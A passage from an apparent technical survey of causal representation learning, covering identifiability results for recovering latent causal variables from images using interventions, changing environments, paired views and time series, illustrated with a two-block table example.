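1. Replace each factor by its percentile. For these factors that changes nothing.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard normal value at that percentile, which gives 0.84 and 0.
3. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives 0.60 and −0.60. The pair is still standard normal and independent.
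4. Turn these values back into percentiles, 0.72 and 0.28.
5. Turn the percentiles back into values of the original distributions, which again changes nothing here.

The new pair is uniform and independent, like the old one. But if the second factor rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the first stays the same, both coordinates of the new pair change, from (0.72, 0.28) to (0.78, 0.34). Other rotations give other maps, which is why the family is infinite.

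Suppose a method finds a representation that separates the original factors perfectly. The same images could equally have come from a world whose real factors are the new pair, and in that world the representation would thoroughly mix the factors. Because the method uses only the images, it would produce the same representation in both worlds, so it can't be right in both. More data would not help, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

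The theorem does not rule out that a network might find the true factors, since real images have structure and an architecture may happen to favour the right solution. But the result then depends on an assumption built into the architecture, and the images alone provide no way to check it.

### The 12,000-model study

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods of the day succeeded in practice. The leading ones were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, reconstructs the image from them, and is penalized if the numbers stray from a simple distribution. The variants modified this penalty to encourage separate factors. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, on seven datasets of simple objects such as cartoon shapes and toy cars.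 They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. The seed had enough effect that a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Lucky runs are also hard to recognise without labels, because the quantities a user can compute without them, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably track disentanglement. Settings that scored best on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another only 59.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A user with labels could compute the disentanglement scores directly, but the learning would then no longer be unsupervised.

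The study also tested whether disentangled representations let later tasks be learned from fewer examples, one of their main promised benefits. For each model, the experimenters trained classifiers to predict the true factors from the representation. They measured efficiency as the average accuracy with 100 labelled examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with greater efficiency. I would not put much weight on this result. As the paper warns, its models did not reliably disentangle anything, so it could not really test the usefulness of a properly disentangled representation. The 2020 commentary cites other work that did find benefits, for example in fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

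An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), raised the count to more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and reached the same conclusions. It also found systematic disagreements between the measures of disentanglement.

These networks are now of historical interest, but the theorem still shapes the field. According to Moran and Aragam, researchers redefined disentanglement from independence to recovery of the true factors, up to reordering and separate rescaling. They then looked for assumptions that make such recovery possible. Some assumptions restrict the mixing function, for instance by requiring that each latent variable has a few observed features that depend on it alone. Others restrict the latent variables, for example by requiring them to change over time in a certain way or depend on a recorded label.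 A third group of methods uses richer data, such as several views of a scene or the results of interventions. None of these approaches is meant to recover arbitrary factors from a set of unrelated images.

### Independent factors are not causal variables

Both impossibility results concern independent factors, which is the easier case. Causal variables usually depend on one another, since a cause carries information about its effects. A method that requires independent coordinates therefore can't recover R and B for the two blocks.

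A model could instead return the noise terms. In the table example, these are the arm's stopping point U and the glide V, which together determine both positions and therefore the whole image. A model can use U and V as its latent variables, with no arrow between them, and build the rule B = U + 5 + V into its decoder. It fits the images exactly as well as the causal model. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the "spurious ICA solution", after independent component analysis. Measured against R and B, it has an R-squared of 1 and an MCC of 0.78.

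The rival model differs from the causal model in more than its labels. When someone picks up the blue block and puts it down at 60, only one equation in the causal model has to change, to B := 60. In the rival model, the glide coordinate becomes 55 − U, so two coordinates that were supposed to be independent now depend on each other. Data from interventions can help because they can reveal this difference, which passive images of the table do not show.

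A learner that looks only for independence can't even single out U and V. Suppose again that stopping points and glides are uniformly distributed, and that the red block is at 36 and the blue one at 60. One independent pair is the red block's position and the percentile of the blue one's position given the red one's, which here is (36, 0.95). Another is the blue block's position and the percentile of the red one's position given the blue one's, which is (60, 0.2). Either pair determines the whole scene. The first starts from the cause and the second from the effect, but a learner that tests only for independence has no reason to prefer either.

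### The direction of the arrows

Even with the exact positions R and B for every image, the learner would still have to determine which one affects the other, and their joint distribution can be factorised in either order.

With more variables, observation can determine the direction of some arrows. In the earlier medical example, toxin exposure causes disease and disease causes symptoms. This chain implies that exposure and symptoms are independent among patients with the same severity of disease. The reversed chain implies the same, and so does a graph in which disease causes both exposure and symptoms. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can distinguish them. If exposure and symptoms both caused the disease, they would be independent overall but generally dependent among patients with equally severe disease, so the data could single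 out that graph.

Stronger assumptions can reveal the causal direction. Suppose the learner knows that the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent noise. The two blocks fit this assumption if red is the cause, because the glide ranges from 0 to 20 wherever the red block stops. If blue were the cause, the spread would depend on its position: with the blue block at 40, the red one could be anywhere from 15 to 35, but with blue at 60, red must be between 35 and 40. The learner can therefore conclude that the arrow runs from red to blue. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this works for linear models only if the variables are not normally distributed. With normal variables, as in the medical example, both directions fit equally well.

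A learner that starts from pixels cannot use this solution unless it first has the right variables. Moran and Aragam distinguish the statistical identifiability of the latent variables from the causal identifiability of the graph between them, and point out that neither implies the other. A learner can recover R and B but get the arrow between them wrong. Yao and colleagues show the reverse failure in simulations, where a standard algorithm can return a fully correct graph for variables that are still mixed together.

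## Recovering variables from interventions and changing environments

Several datasets from the same camera constrain a rival model more than one does, because it has to match all their distributions with a single mixing function. In the earlier example of a block's position Z1 and a lamp's brightness Z2, the variables W1 and W2, rotated by 45 degrees, fitted the images just as well. Suppose someone then installs a less steady lamp, and the variance of Z2 rises from 1 to 4. In the true model one mechanism has changed, but in the rotated model both variances have risen to 2.5 and the two variables, which used to be independent, now have a correlation of 0.6. A learner built on the assumption that a change in conditions affects few mechanisms can therefore reject the rotated model, which it could not do from either dataset alone.

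The comparison works even if the learner knows nothing about the mixing function g. The probability density of an image depends on the density of the latent variables behind it and on how much g stretches or compresses the space around them. The stretching is the same in every dataset, so it cancels when the learner divides the density of an image in one dataset by its density in another:

p₁(x) / p₀(x) = p₁(z) / p₀(z), where x = g(z).

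For the two blocks, the latent density is p(R) · p(B | R). If only the arm's habits change, p(B | R) cancels as well, and the ratio depends only on R. A learner can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If the classifier gives two images different odds, the red block must be in a different position in each. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Modulation Models* that the logarithm of this ratio is common to identifiability proofs that had looked quite different.

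### The linear case

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, studied the simplest version, in which both the causal model and the mixing are linear. Let Z1 and Z2 now follow

Z1 := N1

Z2 := 2·Z1 + N2

where N1 and N2 are independent normal noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. Two sensors record x1 = Z1 + Z2 and x2 = Z1 + 2·Z2. The learner sees only x1 and x2. If it succeeds, it will find that Z1 is 2·x1 − x2 and that Z2 is x2 − x1, up to scale.

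For normal variables with mean zero, the logarithm of the density is, apart from a constant, −½ times a sum with one squared term per mechanism. Here the sum is

Z1² + (Z2 − 2·Z1)².

Expanding this sum in x1 and x2 gives coefficients that form the inverse of the covariance matrix, which the learner can estimate from its data. An intervention on one variable changes only that variable's term.

Suppose the first intervention raises the variance of Z1 to 4. The first term becomes Z1²/4 and the second stays the same, so the sum changes by −0.75·Z1², which is −0.75·(2·x1 − x2)². The entries of the inverse covariance matrix change as follows:

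| Dataset | x1 with x1 | x1 with x2 | x2 with x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 29 | −17 | 10 |
| Variance of Z1 raised to 4 | 26 | −15.5 | 9.25 |
| Change | −3 | 1.5 | −0.75 |

Written as a matrix, the change has rows (−3, 1.5) and (1.5, −0.75). Both rows are multiples of (2, −1), so the matrix has rank one. The learner can conclude that Z1 is proportional to 2·x1 − x2.

The second intervention is perfect and sets Z2 := N2, so Z2 is independent of Z1 in this third dataset. The learner can already compute Z1, so it looks for a weighted sum of x1 and x2 that is uncorrelated with Z1. Every weighted sum of x1 and x2 equals a·Z1 + b·Z2 for some numbers a and b, and its covariance with Z1 in this dataset is a, so a must be zero. This leaves only multiples of x2 − x1, which equals Z2.

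The learner does not need to be told which variable each intervention affected. The change in the inverse covariance has rank one if the target has no causes. If the target has causes, the change has rank two because the old and new squared terms involve different combinations of variables.

Squires and colleagues prove that, for any number of latent variables, an undisturbed dataset and one perfect intervention on each latent variable determine the variables, the graph and the equations, up to order and scale. This requires at least as many observed variables as latent ones, and a mixing that loses no information. In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. In the example, without the third dataset, the learner could take Z2 − 2·Z1 as its second variable. This is the noise N2, which is independent of Z1 in both remaining datasets, so a model with no arrow would fit. Intervening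 only on Z2 would reveal more, because the rank-two change shows that Z2 has a cause, although the numerical coefficients apparently remain undetermined.

*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the theorem to systems with more latent variables than sensors. This version uses statistics beyond the covariances, so the noise must not be normally distributed.

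### When the intervention is softer than assumed

Now suppose that the second intervention only weakens the link, so that the third dataset follows Z2 := Z1 + N2. A learner that assumes a perfect intervention will again look for a weighted sum that is uncorrelated with Z1. This time it finds 2·x2 − 3·x1, which equals Z2 − Z1. Call this variable W2. The learned model fits every dataset:

| Dataset | True equation | Learned equation |
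|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2 | W2 = Z1 + N2 |
| Variance of Z1 raised to 4 | Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2 | W2 = Z1 + N2 |
| Soft intervention on Z2 | Z2 = Z1 + N2 | W2 = N2 |

The two models give exactly the same distribution of x1 and x2 in all three rows, so neither a test of fit nor a larger sample can reveal the mistake. It shows up only under a new intervention. If a robot actually cuts Z2 off from Z1, the learned model treats this as cutting off W2, so it predicts that Z2 − Z1 is unrelated to Z1, which means that Z2 still rises one for one with Z1. In reality, Z2 no longer responds to Z1.

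More soft interventions can reveal that the assumption is false, but they don't identify the correct model. If a fourth dataset follows Z2 := 0.5·Z1 + N2, no single variable W2 is uncorrelated with Z1 in both the third and the fourth dataset, so the learner will detect the error. But once it allows for soft interventions, Z2 − c·Z1 fits for every number c, with the weights 2, 1 and 0.5 becoming 2 − c, 1 − c and 0.5 − c. Leyes Carreno and colleagues prove that no number of soft interventions determines all the parameters of a linear model, even with non-normal noise.

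Squires and colleagues show that soft interventions still let the learner recover which variables are upstream of which, if each variable has one that changes more than just its noise. The learner cannot always tell which arrows are direct. In the chain from toxin exposure to disease to symptoms, it would learn that exposure is upstream of symptoms, but not whether exposure also affects symptoms by a route that bypasses the disease.

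A dataset in which the link is known to be absent would solve the problem, because only c = 0 makes the weight zero there. *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition of this kind. In its models, the weights between latent variables change with some recorded variable, and all the latent influences disappear under a reference condition. The latent variables are then identifiable up to order and scale. If the influences on some variables never disappear, recovery is only partial. The reference condition serves much the same purpose as a perfect intervention, and researchers need grounds for believing that it exists.

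### Nonlinear mixing

The pixels in a camera image are not a linear mixture of object positions. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) argues that the linear theory is still useful as one module of a longer pipeline, because many other methods recover the latent variables only up to a linear mixture.

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, build such a pipeline. They keep the linear causal model with normal noise but allow any smooth mixing function that maps different latent states to different observations. Their proof starts from the ratio of densities. In the example, the log ratio for the first intervention is a constant plus 0.375·Z1², however the camera mixes Z1 and Z2. In general, each log ratio is a quadratic function of the latent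 variables and, apart from any shift in the mean, has rank one or two, like the matrices above. They prove that two models that match on all these datasets can differ only by a linear map of the latent variables. The linear theory then applies, so one perfect intervention per variable identifies everything up to order and scale, while soft interventions identify only the upstream relations.

They also constructed counterexamples to test how far they could relax the assumptions. If every intervention changes only the noise of a variable that has causes, any causal graph is compatible with the data. The theorem fails if the noise may have any distribution, or if interventions may fix a variable at a constant, although such interventions cause no problem under linear mixing.

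So the assumption of normality matters a good deal. The two blocks, for example, would violate it because their stopping points and glides stay within fixed ranges. Buchholz and colleagues call the linear normal model restrictive but a reasonable approximation, and point out that a flexible mixing function can turn normal variables into almost any distribution of images. A good fit to one dataset is therefore no evidence that the true variables are normal, and only the comparison between datasets can count against the assumption.

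The learning algorithm trains a network to distinguish the undisturbed data from each intervened dataset, and constrains the network's last layer to the quadratic form the theory predicts. Even where the theorem guarantees a unique answer, training often failed to find it unless the interventions also shifted the mean of their targets.

### Unrestricted mechanisms

von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the restrictions on the causal model too. The mechanisms and the mixing function can take any form, subject to some general conditions:

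- The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The latent densities are smooth and positive everywhere.
- No causal influences cancel each other exactly.
- The learner knows the number of latent variables.
- Every intervention is perfect and has a single target.

Their general theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each variable. The learner must know which two datasets involve the same variable, but not which variable it is. Suppose the blue block is placed at around 50 in one dataset and around 60 in another, regardless of where the red block is. All other mechanisms are the same in both datasets, so the ratio of the two densities depends only on B. In any rival model, these datasets must also come from two perfect interventions on a single coordinate, so the same ratio depends only on that coordinate. If the ratio always increases with B, different values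 of B give different ratios. The coordinate must therefore be an invertible function of B and cannot depend on R.

Shifting the mean of a normal variable makes the ratio rise steadily in this way, but changing the variance does not, because the ratio is then the same at +1 and −1. The undisturbed dataset can't replace one of the two interventions either, because the blue block's position there depends on the red block, so the ratio would involve both.

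With only two latent variables, an undisturbed dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover them, and the learner need not know which intervention is which. A rival model might then attribute the intervention on V1 to its second variable and the intervention on V2 to its first. von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude this swap with a genericity condition on the ratio p̃(V2) / p(V2 | V1), where p̃(V2) is the distribution of V2 under the intervention on V2. The condition requires that some continuous function of this ratio have a different average in the undisturbed data than in the data from the intervention on V1. In the linear example with the perfect intervention Z2 := N2, the logarithm meets this requirement, because its average is −2 in the undisturbed dataset and −8 after the variance of Z1 has risen to 4.

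The condition can fail only if the intervened and undisturbed mechanisms happen to be tuned to each other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue, plausibly, that this is unlikely for mechanisms chosen at random. But a user can't check the condition directly, because the ratio is defined in terms of variables the user doesn't yet have.

The two-variable case was tested on 50 simulated systems. For each system, separate models were fitted with the right and wrong graphs and the right and wrong targets. The correct combination usually gave the highest likelihood on held-out data, and it was the only one whose MCC came close to 1.

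The theorems still do not determine the order of the variables or their individual scales, and no further interventions can. Suppose the learner has found B³ instead of B, the position of the blue block. Putting the block at 4 then corresponds to setting the learned coordinate to 64. Both descriptions intervene on one variable and produce the same images. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that every intervention has an equivalent description of this kind, so the units have to come from another source, such as a ruler in the picture.

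Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, question how "unknown" the targets are in such results. They prove that, for interventions on single variables, knowing which datasets share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from their names. A laboratory that repeats an experiment with a different setting has this information, but a robot that collects pictures in many different homes probably doesn't.

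### Environments that change several mechanisms

Ng and colleagues therefore look for a theorem that allows soft interventions, requires no knowledge of their targets, and lets several mechanisms change at once. The mixing can be any smooth invertible function. Each latent variable is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and both the function and the noise may vary between environments.

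The method finds the causal order from the bottom up. A variable that affects no other enters the log density only through its own squared term, so the second derivative of the log density with respect to that variable is constant and the third derivatives are zero. For a variable with nonlinear effects, the third derivatives are generally nonzero. The learner can use this difference to find a variable with no effects, work out its causes, fix that part of the graph, and repeat the search among the remaining variables. If all mechanisms are linear in all environments, the third derivatives are zero everywhere, so the method cannot distinguish variables with no effects from the others. This fits the earlier result that soft interventions cannot identify a linear model.

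Given enough variety between environments, the data determine the whole causal graph, but each variable may remain mixed with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly affect every one of its effects. In the chain from toxin to disease to symptoms, the learner recovers exposure and disease up to scale, because exposure has no direct effect on symptoms. The symptom score may remain mixed with disease. For the two blocks, the learner recovers R up to scale, but its second coordinate may be something like B − R, the same kind of mixture that remained after the soft intervention in the linear example.

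The theorem also requires many environments, at least

3n + 3e + t − 2s + 1,

where n is the number of latent variables, e the number of pairs that remain dependent given all the others, t the number of triangles that these pairs form, and s the number of variables without effects. That makes 8 environments for the two blocks and 14 for the three-step chain. For ten variables that all affect one another in some order, it makes 284, when the theorem with paired perfect interventions would need 20.

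Two other approaches recover the latent variables only partially. Li, Pan and Bareinboim, in *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, assume that the user knows the latent graph. Their algorithm determines which variables can be separated from which others using a given collection of datasets, even if hidden factors influence several of the variables. In their example, clinicians want to know how epilepsy drugs change recordings of brain activity. They need to separate the drug from the patient's sleep, which also affects the recordings, but not from seizure control, which the drug is supposed to influence.

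Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, recover the causal graph connecting the latent variables, but not the variables themselves. They need at most one perfect intervention per latent variable and assume nothing about the form of the mechanisms, though the direction of some isolated arrows can remain undetermined. They also require that whenever two latent variables are independent, some pair of their observed effects is independent too, and no such pair exists if every pixel depends on every latent variable.

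### Fewer environments and finite samples

The results so far assume unlimited data, and most need at least one environment per variable. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) improves on both points for linear models. It allows interventions on many variables at once in each environment, with unknown targets, and shows that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

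The interventions hold their target variables constant, so the sensor data in each environment vary only in the directions that belong to the other variables. Suppose there are six latent variables and four environments, and each variable is constant in a different pair of environments. Each variable then varies in the other two environments, and no other variable varies in both of them. The only direction of variation that those two environments share must therefore belong to that variable. Eight environments can cover 70 variables if each variable is constant in a different set of four. Intervening on one variable at a time would require 70 environments in the worst case.

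The learner can use these directions to compute the latent variables from the sensor readings. To find the graph, it needs two undisturbed datasets between which each variable's noise variance changes by a different factor. Only the noise terms are uncorrelated with one another in both datasets, and the formula for each noise term shows the direct causes of the variable it affects.

Lee and colleagues also calculate how much data this takes. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error in the estimated mixing matrix shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Under the only earlier bound they know of, the error shrinks with the fourth root, so halving it would take sixteen times as many. To recover the graph exactly, the weakest causal link must exceed a threshold that grows in proportion to the number of latent variables. Doubling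 the number of variables therefore requires about four times as much data, without which the method may miss weak links.

These guarantees are strong but apply to a narrow class of systems. The mixing has to be linear and free of measurement noise, and the interventions have to remove all variation from their targets. For any two variables, there must also be an environment that holds the first constant but not the second, and another that does the reverse. According to Lee and colleagues, experiments that disable several genes at once might come close to meeting these conditions, but it's unclear how to extend the method to cameras. For nonlinear mixing, Buchholz and colleagues had to exclude interventions that hold their targets constant.

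| Result | Causal model | Mixing | Interventions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect one per variable | Variables and graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, normal noise | Any smooth one-to-one function | One perfect one per variable | Variables and graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any smooth invertible function | Two perfect ones per variable, in known pairs | Variables and graph |
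| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, normal noise | Any smooth invertible function | Any kind, in many environments | Graph, and variables mixed with surrounding parents |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Several variables held constant at once | Variables and graph, with error bounds |

### Predicting unseen interventions

Two models that make the same predictions for every observed environment can still make different predictions for a new one. Yi and colleagues explain that if nothing connects an environment's label with its effect, a model can keep its predictions for all the observed labels and assign an arbitrary effect to an unobserved one. Extrapolation therefore needs an assumption about how the new environment relates to the observed ones.

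Independent mechanisms provide such an assumption for combinations of interventions. If two interventions have different targets and leave all other mechanisms unchanged, the log density ratio for both together is the sum of their separate log ratios. Yi and colleagues prove that models which agree on the undisturbed data and on each intervention separately must also agree on the combination. The theorem requires positive densities everywhere, so it doesn't cover interventions that hold a variable constant.

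In the linear example, the learner can make this prediction without any latent variables by adding the two changes in the inverse covariance matrix to the undisturbed matrix. When Z1 has variance 4 and the soft intervention sets Z2 := Z1 + N2, this correctly gives variances of 17 and 40 for the two sensors and a covariance of 26. The mistaken model with W2 = Z2 − Z1 gives the same numbers. A method may therefore correctly predict combinations of interventions it has seen individually and still have the wrong variables.

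Other assumptions allow further predictions. Suppose an experimenter can switch ten perturbations on or off, and assumes that the log density contains effects of single perturbations and of pairs but none that require three or more together. Then data from the undisturbed system, the ten single perturbations and the 45 pairs determine the distributions for all 1,024 combinations. Similarly, if the log ratio is linear in the dose of a drug, apart from a normalising constant, data at doses 0 and 1 determine the distribution at dose 3. Yi and colleagues derive both cases from the condition that the effect depends linearly on a known description of the environment, so the accuracy of the predictions depends on how good that description is.

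A model needs the correct variables when a new intervention isn't built from old ones. To predict what happens when something cuts Z2 off from Z1 for the first time, the model must have Z2 as a variable, and it will predict wrongly if it has Z2 − Z1 instead. A model that has identified R and B up to scale can predict that moving the blue block by hand will not move the red one, and that moving the red block before the blue one has settled will usually affect both.

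## Recovering variables from paired views, time series and structural restrictions

A robot that films blocks on a table all day also records a time stamp for every frame and a log of its motors, and a second camera may film the same blocks from another side. Several methods use such side information in place of the separate dataset that the theorems on interventions needed for each intervention. Others add no data and instead restrict the structure of the scene.

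### Labels and changing conditions

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, gave the first general proof that a learner can undo a nonlinear mixture of independent variables. Their data are a time series in which the variables are independent of one another but fluctuate more at some times than at others. The method, time-contrastive learning, has three steps:

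1. Cut the series into segments and label every data point with the number of its segment.
2. Train a network to predict the segment from a single data point.
3. Take the outputs of the network's last hidden layer and unmix them with linear independent component analysis.

This works because an ideal classifier has to compute the ratio of densities between segments, and the mixing cancels from that ratio, as it does for datasets from different interventions. Let the block's position Z1 and the lamp's brightness Z2 be independent normal variables with mean 0 and, in the morning, variance 1. If both variances rise to 4 at noon, the log ratio between noon and morning is a constant plus 0.375·(Z1² + Z2²). Every rotation of the axes leaves that sum unchanged, so these two segments aren't enough to identify the original variables. If the lamp's variance returns to 1 in the evening while the block's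 stays at 4, the log ratio between evening and morning is a constant plus 0.375·Z1². The two ratios together give Z1² and Z2² separately.

In general, the variances must change independently enough of one another, and recovering n variables requires at least n + 1 segments. The method recovers a function of each variable, such as its square or absolute value. For normally distributed variables, the data also determine the sign, though Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that the procedure in their proof may be very hard to carry out.

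Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, generalise the segment number to any additional recorded variable u, such as a class label or an earlier observation. Their identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) lets the assumed distribution of the latent variables depend on u, and training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the images given u. The main assumption is that the latent variables are independent given u. Each must also follow a distribution with a fixed number k of adjustable parameters, such as a normal distribution with a variable mean and variance (k = 2).

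The theorem requires nk + 1 values of u whose effects on these parameters differ enough. Two normal variables with changing means and variances therefore need five values of u, and ten such variables need 21. The learner then recovers the variables up to order and separate rescaling. If the variables are normal and only their means change, the learner can still be left with linear mixtures of them, however many values u takes, because rotating variables of equal variance produces other independent normal variables with changing means.

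The likelihood objective avoids one weakness of time-contrastive learning. In a simulation where one recorded signal was enough to identify the segment, the time-contrastive classifier became accurate without unmixing the signals, while iVAE still recovered the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their theorem also covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

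Conditioning on a label does not usually make causally related variables independent. If u is the day of the week, the red block still pushes the blue one on any given day, so iVAE could at best recover the arm's stopping point U and the glide V.

### Pictures before and after an intervention

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) allows the latent variables to affect one another. The learner receives pairs of pictures taken before and after a random intervention, with no label showing which variable the intervention changed. The noise behind all the other variables stays the same within each pair.

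Take again the scene in which the red block stopped at 20 and the blue one at 32. Two possible interventions give these second pictures:

| | R | B | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 32 | 20 | 7 |
| Red block made to stop at 30 | 30 | 42 | 30 | 7 |
| Blue block put at 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 15 |

In the last row, V is the glide that would have taken the blue block to 40 if nobody had touched it. Both R and B change in the second row, but only one of the noise terms U and V changes in each pair. A learner can therefore work out, without a label, which variable each intervention targeted.

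The learner still has to get from the noise terms to the causal variables, and it does this by using the fact that the interventions are perfect. Whoever puts the blue block down chooses its new position without regard to the red one, so the new B is independent of everything in the first picture, while the new implied glide, B − R − 5, still depends on it. The learner looks for a function of the scene whose new value is independent of the old scene, and finds B up to rescaling.

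Brehmer and colleagues prove that the pairs determine all the variables and the graph, up to reordering the variables and rescaling each one separately. Their proof assumes that the variables are real-valued, that every intervention is perfect and has at most one target, and that each variable has some chance of being the target.

Their network maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the pairs and forces the noise terms it infers to be unaffected to be equal in both pictures. An earlier version that represented the causal graph explicitly tended to get stuck on wrong graphs, because learning the graph and learning the variables depended on each other. The final version learns the function from noise terms to causal variables and extracts the graph after training. In simulated pictures of a robot arm and a set of connected lights, it scored 0.97 out of 1 for disentanglement, compared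 with at most 0.39 for three methods that did not model the causal structure. In simpler tests without images, it was reliable up to about ten variables. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, a case the theorem does not cover.

Such pairs are close to counterfactual data. The second picture shows the table as it would have been if the red block had stopped elsewhere and the glide had stayed the same. A simulator can produce it by running the scene again with the same random numbers. A second shove on a real table cannot, because the glide changes. Filming the table before and after moving the red block by hand does not help either, because the blue block has already settled and stays at 32. From those pairs, the learner would find no effect of R on B, which is right for blocks at rest but wrong for a shove.

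*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) points out that these pairs carry much more information than the distributions under intervention alone. This helps explain why Brehmer and colleagues need neither labels nor a second intervention on each variable. They call their setting "far from practical" and leave open whether real video approximates it well enough. The benchmark *Causal Triplet* (2023) contains before-and-after pairs from both real footage and simulations, but its task is to infer the type of action rather than to recover the variables.

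### Several views of the same moment

Two cameras filming the same moment provide paired views without repeating anything. Suppose the first camera shows a red block and a blue block, and the second shows the blue block and a lamp. Each camera has its own encoder. Training rewards the encoders for producing the same features from simultaneous pictures and for keeping as much information as possible in those features. Without the second reward, both encoders could output a constant. Only the blue block appears in both pictures, so features that always agree cannot depend on the red block or the lamp.

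The learner recovers whatever the views share. It can recover a single shared variable up to a rescaling, but several shared variables only up to an invertible mixture of them. A third camera that shows the red block and the lamp would isolate all three objects, because each pair of cameras would then share exactly one object.

The variables may be causally related, but this makes it harder to recover the ones that the views don't share. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) proves that these unshared variables are not identifiable in general, but become identifiable if they are independent of the shared block and the encoder loses no information. If two views share R but not B, the remaining coordinate might be B, B − R or any other quantity that determines B when combined with R.

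The second view can also be an altered copy of the first picture, often made by rotating or recolouring it. Contrastive learning gives matching pictures similar features and unrelated pictures different ones. In the lecture *Causal Representation Learning*, Magliacane (2026) describes how this can isolate the block of variables that the alteration did not change. Researchers who rotate or recolour a picture therefore decide beforehand that the object's orientation or colour does not belong to the block they want.

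Magliacane also covers an earlier theorem that separates individual variables, provided they are independent. The method uses pairs of observations in which some variables stay the same, and it is given the number of unchanged variables but not which ones they are. For every variable, there must be two possible sets of unchanged variables that have only that variable in common. In a scene with a red block, a blue block and a lamp, for example, the red block is the only variable that stays the same both in pairs where only the lamp changes and in pairs where only the blue block changes.

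### Following the robot through time

iVAE requires the latent variables to be independent given u. Unlike the day of the week, the scene's history can meet this requirement when used as u. As Magliacane explains, u can consist of the previous state and the robot's action. If the objects influence one another only from one time step to the next, their new states are independent given u.

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, build on this idea. They assume that the variables at each step depend only on those at the previous step, by rules that do not change, and that a log records which variables received an intervention. The log need not contain the new values, and the interventions can be soft. For a table with a red block, a blue block and a lamp, the method works as follows:

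1. The robot records a frame, acts, and records the next frame along with a flag for each object. A shove of the red block gives the flags (1, 0, 0), and a turn of the lamp's dial gives (0, 0, 1).
2. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, deliberately more than the objects should need.
3. A learned assignment puts each number into a group for the red block, the blue block, the lamp or leftovers.
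4. A network predicts the next values in each object's group from all the current numbers and that object's own flag. The leftovers get no flag.
5. Training adjusts all these parts together to make the recorded frames as probable as possible.

Suppose one of the red block's numbers also carries information about the lamp. When the robot turns the dial, this number changes, but the red block's flag is 0, so the network predicts the number badly. Training can improve the prediction by moving the information to the lamp's group.

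The result is one group of numbers per object. A group can hold several quantities, such as a position and a rotation, possibly mixed together. It contains only what the intervention affects, which Lippe and colleagues call the "minimal causal variable". In their example, a ball moves around inside one of two boxes, and an intervention transfers it to the other box but preserves its position relative to the walls. The learner can then identify which box the ball is in as the causal variable, but it puts the relative position among the leftover numbers.

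The flags also have to differ between objects. If the robot only acts on two objects together, or never acts on either, then in some systems no learner can separate them. One example is a ball whose two coordinates fluctuate equally, because any pair of perpendicular axes describes its motion just as well.

Whether the rules operate only between steps depends partly on the camera's frame rate. At a high frame rate, the red block touches the blue one in one frame and the blue one moves in the next. With one frame per shove, both move within a single step, and CITRIS can't find the right graph. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a successor, iCITRIS, that allows effects within a step but needs perfect interventions.

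A robot's log usually contains motor commands, however, not a list of the objects the robot affected. BISCUIT, a 2023 method from the same line of work, replaces the known flags with unknown ones, which Moran and Aragam describe as unknown binary interventions. In the robot scene, the learner receives the frames and the commands. For each latent variable, it learns a switch, a yes-or-no function of the command and the previous state. The red block's switch should indicate whether the gripper hits the red block. The network then predicts each variable from the previous state and that variable's switch, much as CITRIS does with the flags.

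Each variable's switch must have a different pattern across the commands. Suppose one command makes the arm hit the red block and the lamp's dial, another makes it hit the blue block and the dial, and a third does nothing. Across these commands, the switch is (1, 0, 0) for the red block, (0, 1, 0) for the blue block and (1, 1, 0) for the lamp. The patterns all differ, so the learner can separate the three variables even though no command affects the lamp alone. Each additional command doubles the number of possible patterns, so the number of commands can grow much more slowly than the number of variables.

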